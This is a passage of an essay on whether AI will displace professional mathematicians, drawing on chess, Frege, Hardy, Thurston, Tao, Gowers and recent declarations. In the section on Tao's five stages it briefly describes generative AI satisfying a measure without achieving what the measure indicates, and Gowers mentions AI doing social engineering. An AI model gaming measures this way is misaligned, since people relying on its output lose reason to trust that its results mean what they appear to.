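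He explains the gap by the usefulness of mathematics. Society supports mathematics, mostly through taxes, because engineers need it for bridges and circuits, scientists for analysing messy data and economists for modelling business cycles. Chess exists because people like playing it and watching grandmasters play. An amateur who let an engine choose the moves would miss the point. Fans could watch engines, which play much better, but they hardly care which engine wins. They want to see how Hikaru Nakamura reacts when Magnus Carlsen unexpectedly sacrifices a pawn, and to imagine what he is thinking.

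The people who cross a bridge and the engineers who design it want it to stay up, and Häggström writes that they "do not much care" whether a person or an AI did the mathematics. If AI produces better mathematics at a lower cost, society will have little reason to use human mathematics, and stressing the human side of the subject will not save the profession as it saved chess. This argument, like Borretti's remark about engines, implies that chess is protected by being useless. Mathematicians are paid because their subject is useful, and that usefulness also gives the people who pay them a reason to prefer a cheaper supplier.

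Correspondence chess has no practical use either, but that did not protect it from engines, which suggests that a lack of practical use is not enough. Chess players also needed an audience or opponents who wanted human play, and a way to keep engines out.

Häggström's argument applies to other occupations too. Six months earlier, the programmer Susam Pal wrote in *Deep Blue* (2026) that programmers lack the "protected space" of chess players, because most other people care only that a program works.

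Mathematicians could still be safe if, like grandmasters, they had spectators. In *Centaur Math* (Computational Complexity, August 19, 2026), Fortnow notes that we still enjoy watching two "sub-AI" humans play chess, but adds, "I doubt the same would hold for sub-AI mathematicians." His doubt seems justified, since amateurs can follow much of a chess game as it unfolds, while few people could follow a year's work on a theorem. Mathematicians have never earned their living from spectators, so they would lose no existing income if he is right. But they could not then rely on the source of income that has kept the best chess players in work, which Zeilberger's fifty grandmasters would also need.

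### Thomae, Frege and Hardy on chess

The contrast between a game and a useful science is older than computers. In 1898 Johannes Thomae, a mathematician at the University of Jena, compared arithmetic with chess at the start of a textbook on complex analysis. He defended formalism, the view that someone who does arithmetic need not ask what numbers are, only what arithmetic requires of them. On this view, arithmetic is "a game with signs which one may well call empty", as translated by Lawrence (2023) in *Frege, Thomae, and Formalism*. The signs have no content in the game except the behaviour the rules give them, just as a bishop in chess is defined by how it moves.

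Thomae immediately added that the rules of chess are arbitrary, whereas the rules of arithmetic allow numbers to "perform essential service for us in the knowledge of nature".

Thomae's colleague Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, attacked him in the second volume of *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* (Basic Laws of Arithmetic) in 1903. Both men thought that usefulness separated arithmetic from a game, though people sometimes retell the quarrel as if Thomae had called arithmetic a game and Frege had pointed out that it was useful. Frege objected that Thomae put the usefulness outside arithmetic, as a matter for other sciences. He wrote in section 91, as translated in *Translations from the Writings of Gottlob Frege*, that it is "applicability alone" that "elevates arithmetic from a game to the rank of a science", so arithmetic cannot leave applicability out. He argued that nobody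 can apply a chess position to anything because it expresses no thought, while a physicist can use an equation because it expresses a thought that can be true.

Frege was explaining what makes arithmetic a science, not who should pay for it, but his criterion still suits Häggström's purpose. An equation expresses the same thought whoever derived it, so a theorem proved by a machine is as applicable as one proved by a person, whereas what chess fans value depends on who is playing.

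Frege also imagined asking someone to derive a theorem of his logical system from its formulas and rules, without explaining what any sign meant. He thought the person might well succeed, as one might solve a chess problem, but would miss the train of thought that had made the work interesting. Lean's kernel also checks proofs by applying formal rules, without using what the signs mean.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formalism in the Philosophy of Mathematics*, it is doubtful that Thomae held the crude view that Frege attacked. Lawrence argues that Thomae used chess mainly to illustrate a change of perspective. A chess player ignores the fact that the queen is a piece of wood, and a mathematician can similarly treat an unending sequence of fractions as a single number to add and multiply. Klaas Landsman and Kirti Singh are much friendlier to the comparison than Frege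 was, but in *Is mathematics like a game?* (2023) they still find it "far too simple" to liken mathematics to a single game. They describe it as many connected practices with rules, some for proving theorems and others for applying them. So even philosophers sympathetic to the comparison have had to account for applications, which chess does not have.

The Cambridge number theorist G. H. Hardy distinguished mathematics from chess by its seriousness rather than its usefulness. In *A Mathematician's Apology*, Hardy (1940) calls a chess problem, a composed position with a set task such as forcing mate, "genuine mathematics" that is nevertheless "in some way 'trivial'". He adds that "chess problems are the hymn-tunes of mathematics". They can be ingenious and even beautiful, but their ideas are limited and connect with nothing outside the game, whereas a serious theorem links ideas that matter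 across mathematics. In his view, a theorem's seriousness does not depend on its practical consequences, which he thought "usually negligible". He knew that the public respected mathematics for its bridges, steam-engines and dynamos, but he did not think the real case for the subject rested on "these crude achievements".

Hardy compared mathematics with chess problems. He did not regard a chess game as pure mathematics, because psychology also plays a part in it. The fans Häggström describes watch chess for that psychology, so the part of chess that Hardy left out of mathematics has also kept professional players in work.

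### Does usefulness pay for pure mathematics?

If Hardy was right that little good mathematics has practical uses, universities have long paid for something other than usefulness, which is a difficulty for Häggström. The mathematics used to design an ordinary bridge is also mostly old, so bridge designers have little need for new research, whether it comes from people or machines. Häggström answers part of this in a footnote. He accepts that governments fund pure mathematics whose relevance to applications is unclear at best, but he believes this funding would shrink to almost nothing if mathematics as a whole were not so powerful in practice. He gives no evidence about budgets, though the claim is plausible. On his account, pure mathematicians are funded because of the reputation of the useful part of the subject. That reputation could survive the arrival of AI, and the money could still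 go to computers instead of people.

Barak makes a stronger reply. Hardy wrote in 1940 that nobody had found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity, and that nobody seemed likely to for many years. Relativity now matters for GPS, and number theory for public-key cryptography. Hardy also remarked that an engineer needed to know only how many primes there are below a billion, but widely used forms of cryptography rely on primes hundreds of digits long. Nobody can tell in advance which piece of pure mathematics will prove useful, and its use can take a long time to appear. Barak concludes that it would be unwise to replace human researchers with "artificial scholarly communities" any time soon. He argues that even if those communities could produce the same value, we could not verify it in the near future.

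This is a good reason not to dismantle human research quickly, but a weaker defence of the present number of posts. If nobody can predict which theorems will matter in fifty years, a government might reasonably buy as many as possible from the cheapest source. The argument still supports keeping people as insurance, in case research run by machines goes wrong in ways that nobody notices for decades, but that could take far fewer mathematicians than the profession has today. The delay also makes cuts politically easier, since a minister who cuts a mathematics department will be long out of office before anyone misses the results.

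Barak's other defence is education, which he expects to be as important as ever. Häggström says people earn their living from mathematics mainly through teaching and research, but his argument deals almost entirely with research. Training engineers is as practical a service as supplying them with theorems, and students may care more about who teaches them than people on a bridge care about who did the calculations. How much of the profession teaching could support depends on who pays mathematicians and for what.

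### Mathematics as an art

One could also defend mathematics as an art rather than for its usefulness. Lazić holds that mathematics is only mathematics if people do it, just as literature is only literature if people write it. Barak thinks Weinreich's position fits this view, and he partly shares the sentiment, saying that number theory would have been beautiful even without cryptography.

Häggström replies that the audience is too small. People already object to state support for opera because few taxpayers enjoy it, and the audience for a new idea in a proof is even smaller, since only specialists in the same subfield can appreciate it. Explaining the beauty of simple classical results like Pythagoras' theorem might reach more people, but he doesn't expect it to attract a mass following or provide an income for everyone who now works as a mathematician.

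Hardy, however, thought that there were "few more 'popular' subjects than mathematics", and that more people were probably interested in it than in music. His evidence was the masses of chess players, who can all recognize a beautiful problem, along with bridge players and readers of newspaper puzzle columns. But these people enjoy what he called the hymn-tunes of mathematics, and they can have as many puzzles as they like without paying anyone to do research.

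Opera only partly supports Häggström's argument, because some governments subsidize it despite the complaints, so a small audience need not rule out public money. That money would probably support mathematics only on the scale of opera, with a few well-known institutions rather than a research group in every university.

### People who can judge and apply the results

Another reply to the objection is that the usefulness of mathematics works in mathematicians' favor. If theorems become easy to produce, engineers and scientists will have many more to choose from, and they will need people who can tell which ones fit their problems. Pal expects something similar in software, with credit going increasingly to people who define problems well and make technology useful in messy real situations. Fortnow compares current AI to a good doctoral student with enormously broad knowledge who still needs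 direction and encouragement, and whose work needs checking.

Frege saw the need for such work in 1903. He complained that the formalists left the task of applying arithmetic to geometers, physicists and astronomers, who would "decline the occupation with thanks", so that no science took it on. A physicist who took over formulas without a sense might wrongly assume that they expressed proven truths, and would gain at best an illusion of knowledge. Frege wanted the arithmetician to help by giving the formulas a meaning general enough for all the sciences that use them.

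The same gap can exist between a Lean proof and its users. Lean cannot check whether a theorem's assumptions hold for a particular river or aircraft wing. Someone has to know enough mathematics to tell which of the two Navier–Stokes results of 2026, if either, matters for a given purpose.

Many of the people who do this work may be engineers or statisticians with good mathematical training rather than research mathematicians. Häggström's point about the bridge applies to judging as well as proving. If a machine became better than any person at choosing the right theorem and checking its assumptions, the people crossing would be safer relying on the machine. He thinks it more likely than not that AI will also surpass people in the roles Borretti lists as remaining for mathematicians, unless its development hits an unexpected ceiling. If it does surpass them, the usefulness of mathematics would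 create extra work for mathematicians only until machines judged mathematical results better than they do.

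## The objection that mathematics exists for human understanding

Häggström treats mathematicians as suppliers of theorems and asks whether a machine will supply them more cheaply. Many mathematicians object that their job is to help other people understand mathematics, and that proofs are one way to do this. If so, a machine that proves a theorem nobody understands has not done the main part of the job. A chess engine's job is done when it wins, so on this view the comparison with chess fails.

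### Thurston and the field he emptied

William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, gave the best-known statement of this view in his 1994 paper *On proof and progress in mathematics*. He was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had warned against speculative mathematics and used some of Thurston's work as an example. Thurston asked how mathematicians "advance human understanding of mathematics" rather than how they prove theorems, because the second question assumes that progress consists of proving theorems.

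William Thurston cited the long controversy over the computer proof of the four-color theorem as evidence that people want a proof they can understand, as well as the knowledge that the theorem is true. He thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem's truth. He compared these people to beginners at computing who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find they have no use for the list.

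Thurston half-seriously defined mathematicians as "those humans who advance human understanding of mathematics", and admitted that this was almost circular. No machine could be a mathematician by that definition, but universities could still stop hiring the people who meet it.

Thurston's account of his own career is better evidence. As a graduate student he worked on foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, like the pages of a book. He quickly proved several dramatic theorems, including one that settled which spaces have a foliation. Within a couple of years mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the subject because he was "cleaning it out". Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. Graduate students stopped studying it, and soon he moved on too.

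Thurston thought the field still had good questions, and he blamed its decline on two other things. His papers relied on background that few readers shared, so newcomers found the key proofs very hard to learn. He had also assumed that people wanted answers, when they wanted to understand things for themselves and get credit for their own theorems. He wrote in 1994 that few mathematicians then understood anything close to what specialists had known at the field's height.

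When William Thurston turned to three-dimensional spaces, he sent notes on his ways of thinking to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and he was slow to publish proofs of all his results. Other people found their own proofs and got credit for them, and the subject thrived. He concluded that his colleagues had needed to learn how he thought more than they had needed his proofs.

Thurston's essay draws on his own memory of two fields, and he was partly defending himself. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget this. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn praised his vision but complained that he had steered the discussion away from what they saw as the key issues, honest claims about what had been proved and a reliable written record. Lean now largely meets their concern, at least for results that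 have a formal proof, but it does not address Thurston's concern with human understanding.

The foliations story is a fair warning for 2026 because it involved no machine. One person answered questions faster than others could absorb the answers, much as OpenAI did when it released hundreds of papers at once. Better exposition would have removed only one of the two causes Thurston gave, because students might still have avoided foliations if they expected him to prove every good theorem first.

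### Tao's five stages

Thurston's argument reappears in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026), an essay based on Tao's public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. Tao sets aside the dispute about what AI can do by asking readers to assume that it will soon handle a reasonable fraction of research tasks at a reasonable cost. He then asks what mathematicians are trying to achieve.

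His partial list of goals includes solving open problems, developing theories and techniques, understanding the world, sustaining a community, training the next generation, adding to a shared body of knowledge and making works of lasting beauty. In the past, progress on one of these usually brought progress on the others. For example, someone might invent a new technique while solving a hard problem. Other researchers would take it up, train students and write textbooks, and eventually the theory would prove useful elsewhere. Mathematicians could therefore use the number of solved problems as a rough measure of progress on the other goals.

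Tao thinks AI will break this connection, and he cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. He gives two reasons why AI is especially likely to have this effect. Generative AI aims at output that looks satisfactory, so it is good at satisfying a measure without achieving what the measure is supposed to indicate. AI companies also profit from achievements that they can quote and compare, such as solved problems.

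The first reason applies more to proofs in ordinary prose than to proofs in Lean, because Lean checks validity directly. A company that optimizes for Lean proofs gets valid ones, but it may not get the other benefits that used to come with a valid proof, such as human understanding.

Tao then takes the goal of solving as many problems as possible and keeps amending it until it describes what mathematicians want. He ends with five stages:

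1. Proof generation, in which someone finds an argument.
2. Verification that the argument is correct. Mathematicians needed this stage long before AI, since any of them with a public email address receives a steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis.
3. Exposition, in which someone writes the argument so that other mathematicians can follow it.
4. Digestion and acceptance, in which other mathematicians referee the result, absorb it and use it in their own work.
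5. Canonicalization, in which the field gives the result its natural generality and its right proof, which is often not the first one, connects it to neighbouring results and teaches it from standard textbooks.

Until now, he writes, only the first stage was an explicit goal. He expects AI to get much better at exposition, but thinks writing can be too smooth. When people write up a proof, the hard parts usually leave traces, such as an apology, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation, and readers can see from these where to slow down. As a young man, Tao covered a 1991 paper by the analyst Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

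Canonicalization is the slowest stage and, in his view, the most valuable. Many applications become possible only after it, and AI companies have trained their models on its results. He predicts that, unless policy changes, AI will generate proofs faster than people can check, explain, referee or organize them, and proofs will pile up before every later stage. He calls this "proof indigestion".

To counter it, he would give less credit for being first to a proof and more for digesting one. He suggests that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. Even when a computer has verified a proof, he would call it "incomplete" until some person can explain it well.

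Tao's stages explain why machines that have surpassed people at the first two have not yet taken over the whole job, but they are less helpful for predicting who will do the other three. He says that authors and their tools can encourage acceptance but cannot produce it, which is true almost by definition, because nobody can understand a proof on someone else's behalf. That makes people necessary as readers but does not show that they are necessary as writers, and universities rarely pay anyone just to read. Tao's assumption also covers only a reasonable fraction of research tasks, so he does not have to say what would happen if AI became better than people at all five stages.

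### Two public declarations and their critics

In June 2026, two months before Tao's essay appeared, a working group of 16 people published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). It grew out of a conference in the Dutch city of Leiden the previous September, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. More than 4,400 people have signed it. The group lists five values that it wants to protect:

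- Proofs give the highest degree of certainty and also convey why a result is true.
- Results have authors, who take credit for them and responsibility for their correctness.
- Anyone can in principle check an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment.
- Mathematicians share standards of depth, difficulty and significance.
- Mathematics produces understanding, clarity and judgment in the people who shape it, as well as a body of results.

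The group thinks AI threatens all five. One of its recommendations is that professional organizations consider requiring human descriptions of the main arguments in machine-made proofs. It does not rank understanding above everything else, and it accepts that people do mathematics for many reasons, including practical ones. One member, Michael Harris, went further in a separate article, *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026), calling the expansion of human understanding the "primary goal" of mathematics.

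Twenty-five Fields medallists, including Tao, Peter Scholze and Pierre Deligne, took the same position on September 11, three days after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof. Their letter, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", calls problem solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding (quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*). The medallists object to AI companies using mathematical problems as a benchmark, and warn that a flood of true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

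第一财经's Chinese news report *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026) summarizes the medallists' reasoning more fully. Famous problems served as landmarks because whoever solved one had usually found a new idea. Mathematicians then discussed the idea and simplified it until graduate students, and sometimes undergraduates, could learn it, which could take decades or even centuries. The medallists think mathematicians will still have to do this work when AI produces a correct new idea, because the idea will not come alive unless they develop it. They also want students to keep struggling with problems, since that is how students learn to do research.

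By September 16 more than 7,200 people had signed the letter. Gowers and Tsimerman, both Fields medallists, were not among them. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that people learn from attempting a problem whether or not they solve it. At about 11 he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, which helped him years later when he was taught about such sequences. But he objects to the claim that understanding is the goal and problem solving the means. He writes that mathematicians range from those who solve problems in order to understand to those who try to understand in order to solve problems. He counts himself among the problem solvers and doesn't want anyone to tell them that their temperament is wrong.

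Gowers's point makes "mathematics exists for human understanding" look less like a fact about the subject and more like one group's ranking of its aims. Problem solvers like him have more to lose from AI, since a machine that solves a problem first takes away what they enjoy most. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, a post from July, Gowers says he had twice watched a model solve, in one attempt, a problem he was fond of and had thought hard about. He writes that this was not pleasant, though he was quite pleased to see the problems solved.

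Other critics asked why mathematicians had not been rewarding understanding if it was the goal. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding. But in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he notes that departments count papers and citations and judge young researchers by their publication lists. He finds it strange to build institutions that reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) makes a similar argument from Thurston's position. Collas regards proofs as the residue of mathematical work, and thinks the economics of the field treated them as the product long before anyone trained a model.

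Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown videos about mathematics, proposes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that a new and compelling "motivated explanation" should earn academic credit similar to what a new proof has earned. He adds that if outsiders think proof-generating machines make mathematicians obsolete, mathematicians have to correct them through the kinds of work they reward. He is right that the claim that mathematics exists for human understanding would be more convincing to a dean or a minister if hiring committees already acted on it.

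### Whether an unread proof is a proof

This dispute became a practical one when Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis without a readable paper. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable. For most of history, they write, anyone who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that made it true, and could then pass those ideas on to others. Most people treat the formal proof as the ideal and the ordinary written proof as an imperfect version of it. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of AI-generated formal proofs may lead mathematicians to choose a different ideal.

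Their most interesting argument is about trust. A reader can in principle go through a proof alone, and so has a reason to believe the theorem that doesn't depend on anyone's word. Someone who accepts 17 million lines of Lean relies on a program. However, many people have run the proof of the Riemann hypothesis through several independently written checkers, so nobody has to take Alpöge's word for it. Confidence in the proof is more like confidence in an experiment that many laboratories have repeated. It is very well founded, but it doesn't explain why the theorem is true.

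The two philosophers' argument does not cast doubt on the Riemann hypothesis itself. The check establishes that it is true, so a number theorist whose paper assumes it can now delete the assumption. Thurston recognized this use of proofs. He wrote that people sometimes want a validated result only so that they can quote it and rely on it, and that colleagues had used his own theorem on three-dimensional spaces in that way. But a number theorist who hoped that a proof would explain why the primes behave as they do must still wait for someone to extract the explanation.

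The disagreement is over what a proof is for. According to the first Leiden value, proofs provide certainty and understanding together, as they nearly always did until recently. Tao would call a proof without the understanding incomplete, and the Clay Mathematics Institute now also ties acceptance for its prizes to human understanding. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies, in the same Proofs and Prompts post as Doğan, that standards of proof and understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups is already more than any one person can fully absorb, and mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not digested. He compares the coming change to the arrival of atomic clocks and GPS, which made it easy to find the time and longitude after centuries of scientific effort.

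Nguyen's comparison works for people who only need the answer. A sailor can use GPS to find the ship's position without understanding how it works. But a mathematician who wants to build a new theory on a result usually needs to know why it is true and how far it extends.

Suppose a library held a checked proof of every theorem. A visitor could settle any question she could state precisely, but she would still have to know which questions were worth asking and what the answers meant. Thurston's beginner had the same trouble with the printout of primes. The visitor would need a good guide, but nothing so far shows that the guide must be human.

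### Gowers's question

Gowers put this difficulty most clearly in his July post about the Leiden Declaration, which he had also declined to sign. He asks readers to imagine that AI solves many open problems and Lean confirms the solutions, but the proofs are badly written. Mathematicians would be missing something they value. He then supposes that a language model could also explain the ideas behind any of these proofs very well, in as much or as little detail as anyone wanted, and asks whether mathematicians should resist such a future, and why.

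One possible reason for people to keep doing mathematics themselves is that AI would take most of the fun out of research. Gowers would be sad to lose a way of life that has sustained him for forty years, but he distrusts this argument because it would mean everyone doing mathematics the slow way for the pleasure of a tiny minority. He also doesn't think that theorems need human authors. People might come to accept theorems that belong to nobody, just as they accept that most stars have no name.

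He does want to reward explanation. If one person gets a model to solve an important problem in a single attempt, and a second person works through the solution and teaches it to others, he thinks the second should get most of the credit. He suggests that research mathematicians may in future choose what is worth knowing from the many AI-generated results and write beautiful books about it.

Gowers then asks himself the question he would put to anyone who proposed such a role: "why do you think that AI wouldn't be able to do it?" A future version of ChatGPT might talk briefly with a reader about her tastes and background, then write the ideal textbook for her. Gowers expects people to be better at this kind of selection for a little while, but sees no reason to think it is a fundamentally human ability.

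Most of the proposals described above are vulnerable to this question. Tao's rule requires a person who can explain a result, but that person could have learned it from a machine. Sanderson's credit for explanations would reward people only while they wrote better explanations than AI, or while committees ignored the ones AI wrote. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch expect a turn toward judgment and communication, but this would save jobs only if AI remained worse than people at these tasks or employers still wanted people to do them.

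*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* replies to Doğan, who had asked why AI should be good at proving theorems but incapable of explaining them. The essay's position requires only that mathematicians wait for an explanation before they accept a result, and does not assume that AI will be unable to provide one. This rule is reasonable, but AI could satisfy it by supplying an explanation that people could follow, so the rule protects understanding but no particular job.

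### The pandemic thought experiment

Gowers worries most about the loss of a shared culture. He imagines a world without AI in which a pandemic kills every mathematician and nobody else. All the books and papers would survive, but nobody would know how to use them, and it would take decades to revive the subject.

Then he imagines a world with AI and no pandemic. People no longer see a reason to spend years becoming research mathematicians. After a decade or two, the literature has grown enormously, in some form, but no community shares an understanding of any part of it. Nearly all of mathematics has become like the areas that survive only in old papers that nobody reads. In the terms used here, people would have abandoned mathematics, possibly without dismissing any mathematicians.

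The thought experiment shows that a large part of mathematical knowledge exists only in people. Thurston had learned the same thing as a graduate student at Berkeley, where he was suspicious when specialists relied on facts nobody had written down, until he found they could produce a proof whenever he asked. In a 2010 post, reproduced in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), he wrote that "Mathematics only exists in a living community of mathematicians". Foliations are a small real case of what Gowers fears. The papers survived after the experts left the field, but twenty years later few mathematicians could say what those experts had known.

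The two versions of the story support different conclusions, however. After the pandemic, recovery is slow because nobody is left to teach. In the second version, Gowers supposes that AI can explain anything to anyone, so a student could start reviving a dead area at once, but nobody wants to. If AI explains as well as he imagines, a lost field might be fairly easy to recover, which weakens the case for paying people to keep every field alive. If it explains less well than that, mathematicians still have work to do as explainers.

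Gowers also mentions that even with perfect teachers, if everyone learned mathematics from a private tutor for their own satisfaction, they would miss the pleasure of discussing it together. He half-jokingly adds that an AI could restore this by teaching many people the same things, though an AI capable of that sort of social engineering would raise its own safety problems.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, makes an even stronger assumption about AI and sees the danger in universities. At the August meeting at OpenAI, he told a story in which AI becomes "robustly superhuman" at mathematics and mathematical progress stalls anyway. Litt (2026) writes in *The End of Mathematics* that this is not a prediction. A month later, in *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) explained that in the story the design of academic institutions causes human understanding, and possibly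 mathematics itself, to stall. He thinks this is plausibly what will happen if academic mathematics does not adapt, but that people can understand more than they do now even when new mathematics depends less on human understanding.

### Wanting to understand and being paid to understand

Most of these arguments give good reasons to expect that people will keep wanting to understand mathematics. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) considers an AI that is arbitrarily powerful compared with humans, and predicts that human mathematics will probably flourish, because people will still want to understand the machine's results and can take in only so much at a time. *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) describes a possible split in which one branch of mathematics belongs to people and centres on human contact and the pleasure of understanding.

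Wanting to understand a subject doesn't guarantee that an employer will pay for it. Many people want to understand the Roman Empire or the night sky, and most of them study it at their own expense.

Chess players study an engine's moves to understand them. When an engine recommends a move that looks wrong, a grandmaster tries to work out its purpose, because she will have to play similar positions without the engine. She can earn money from this understanding because tournaments ban engines during play. An amateur may study the same move just as hard, but pays to do so, through books, lessons and subscriptions.

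A mathematician who has worked out why a machine's proof succeeds has no equivalent of a chess or Go tournament in which to use that knowledge. A lecture comes closest, because the lecturer has to answer students' questions on the spot. Otherwise, someone outside mathematics has to decide that society needs people who understand the subject even when machines understand it better, or at least explain it better.

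Gowers's pandemic gives such a person a reason to pay for posts, possibly more of them than Tao's rule would require. Tao's rule needs only one competent speaker for each published result, while a living tradition needs groups of people in every area who talk to one another, correct one another and train successors. But the benefit is spread over everyone and lies mostly in the future, so no company or student has much reason to pay for it alone. The money would have to come from governments, foundations or universities, as most funding for pure mathematics does now, and they would be paying for understanding without new theorems to count.

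The need for human explainers may also last for some time. Gowers thinks AI will eventually be better than people at every part of mathematics. He accepts that this might happen within two or three years, but does not rule out that mathematicians will "get lucky" and do interesting work with AI for quite a bit longer before their contribution becomes unnecessary.

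## The view that mathematics has no end and AI will remain a partner

Some people expect mathematicians to work alongside AI for much longer than Gowers expects, because they think mathematics is a different kind of activity from chess. Chess has fixed rules, a finite number of positions and one goal, whereas mathematicians choose their own questions, definitions and standards for what is interesting, and can always choose new ones.

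In Boston Review, Harris finds a related gap in the syllogism he quotes about Go. Even if mathematics were a game, the syllogism lacks the premise that what is true of one game is true of every other.

### What it means to solve a game

Endgame tablebases show what a complete answer to a game looks like. A tablebase gives the result under perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left. The program that builds it works backwards from checkmate. It first marks a position as won if the player to move can give checkmate. It then marks a position as lost if every legal move gives the opponent a won position, and as won if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost one. It repeats this step until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. The process requires no judgment, and it must end because the number of positions is finite.

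Tablebases now cover all chess positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, and their results are final. According to Lichess' *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, Bojun Guo generated the seven-piece tables in five months on two machines. They contain 423,836,835,667,331 positions, by the count in a Lichess forum post. In one of these positions, Black can hold out for 517 moves.

Chess as a whole, which starts with 32 pieces, is nowhere near this point. The seven-piece set of endgame tablebases takes up more than 18 terabytes, and each extra piece multiplies the space by over a hundred, according to ChessBase's *8-piece endgame tablebases*. Lichess' *Op1* announces a partial eight-piece set of 63 tebibytes. In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, a programmer posting as syzygy, who has written software to build the full set, does not expect to see it before the end of 2030.

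Engines surpassed the best players at a game that nobody has solved. This weakens the argument that AI will remain a partner because mathematics has no end, since machines can become better than people at a subject without finishing it.

### Why no procedure can settle every mathematical question

A tablebase for mathematics would mark every statement as true or false. In the early twentieth century the mathematician David Hilbert hoped that a single formal system could capture all mathematical truth. Harris recounts how Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 ended that hope. Gödel showed that if a consistent set of axioms covers ordinary arithmetic, and a mechanical procedure can recognize the axioms, then some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from them.

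A shorter route goes through the halting problem, which Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026) recommends to students who want to learn the limits of computers. The problem is to write a program that takes any program and any input and always reports correctly whether that program would eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such program can exist.

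Suppose a program H could always determine correctly whether any given program stops on a given input. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program P, uses H to find out whether P stops when its input is its own text, and does the opposite. When D runs on its own text, it runs forever if H's answer is that D stops, and it stops if H's answer is that D runs forever. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

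Whether a particular program stops is a precise mathematical question, so a procedure that settled every mathematical question would solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do. A computer could list all possible Lean proofs in order of length and check each one. If Lean's axioms proved or refuted every statement of the form "this program stops", and never proved a false one, this search would solve the halting problem. Some of these statements therefore have neither a proof nor a refutation in Lean. New axioms can settle some of them, but others will always remain.

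Proofs that do exist can also be hard to find in practice, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. If P equalled NP, a computer could in theory find any reasonably short formal proof efficiently. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow recalls a joke from 2000 that a proof of P = NP would earn all seven Millennium Prizes, since it could be used to solve the other six problems. He believes that P does not equal NP.

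Fortnow's *The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians* (Computational Complexity, February 2026) describes mathematics as "a field of infinite concepts" and adds that there will always be more to explore, "as Gödel showed". Gödel's theorem supports only part of this. It guarantees that no fixed set of axioms will settle every mathematical statement, but not that anyone will care about the unsettled ones, and it does not explain where new concepts come from.

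These limits do not give people an advantage over machines either. A mathematician who works from Lean's axioms cannot prove anything that those axioms do not imply. If she adopts a new axiom because it seems right, a machine can adopt it too. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued that human mathematicians escape Gödel's limit. But their argument requires people to know that their own reasoning is consistent, which is hard to justify because people make mistakes.

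The freedom to invent new questions is a better defence, but it protects mathematicians only if people learn to handle those questions faster than machines do. AlphaZero used one method for Go and chess and needed only the rules, so players who invented a new board game to escape the engines would probably not stay ahead for long.

Daniel Litt gives another reason to expect endless work. His version of the library of all proofs, quoted in Understanding AI, has excellent guides. He thinks mathematicians would be "unbelievably excited", start asking questions at once, and work until they understood the answers. This is plausible, but they would be studying existing proofs rather than proving theorems themselves.

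### Technical details and computation

Yu Deng, a Fields medalist at the University of Chicago, expects AI to help mathematicians instead of replacing them. He told Understanding AI that people would come up with new theories, ideas and frameworks, and AI would do "some of the technical details". He expects AI to grow stronger, "but then we'll redefine what are technical details". Speaking to the Chinese broadcaster CGTN in August, he used an image from Go, advising people not to rush to place their stone (CGTN's *AI“杀死”数学家？* (2026)).

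Many of the more than 20 mathematicians whom Understanding AI interviewed in July already worked roughly as Deng describes. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, uses OpenAI's Codex. He starts with a picture of the project and its methods, then tells the AI which papers to read and which approach to follow, and lets it fill in the details. Alonso Castillo-Ramirez got ChatGPT to construct a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change by a simple rule) with special properties that he needed, as one part of a larger research project.

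Jordan Ellenberg described the same moving boundary in his 2014 book *How Not to Be Wrong*. Many calculations that once counted as research now get no more credit than adding ten-digit numbers, because "once your laptop can do it, it's not mathematics anymore". He wrote that mathematicians had stayed just ahead of the computers. He expected that if machines took over much of what now counts as research, mathematicians would reclassify it as computation. He made an exception for machines that completely surpass human mental powers and end civilization.

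The mathematician Urs Schreiber compares AI to the steam engine, which put people who cared about horses out of business but gave an enormous boost to people who cared about transport. In *Math in the Age of AI*, he expects the routine parts of mathematics to become a recreation, as mental arithmetic did after the pocket calculator.

Under Ellenberg's rule, machines never do "mathematics", because whatever they take over gets another name. But there may still be little left for people to do, or no one willing to pay them for it. Calculation is a good test of the rule because people once earned a living from it.

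### The occupation of human computer

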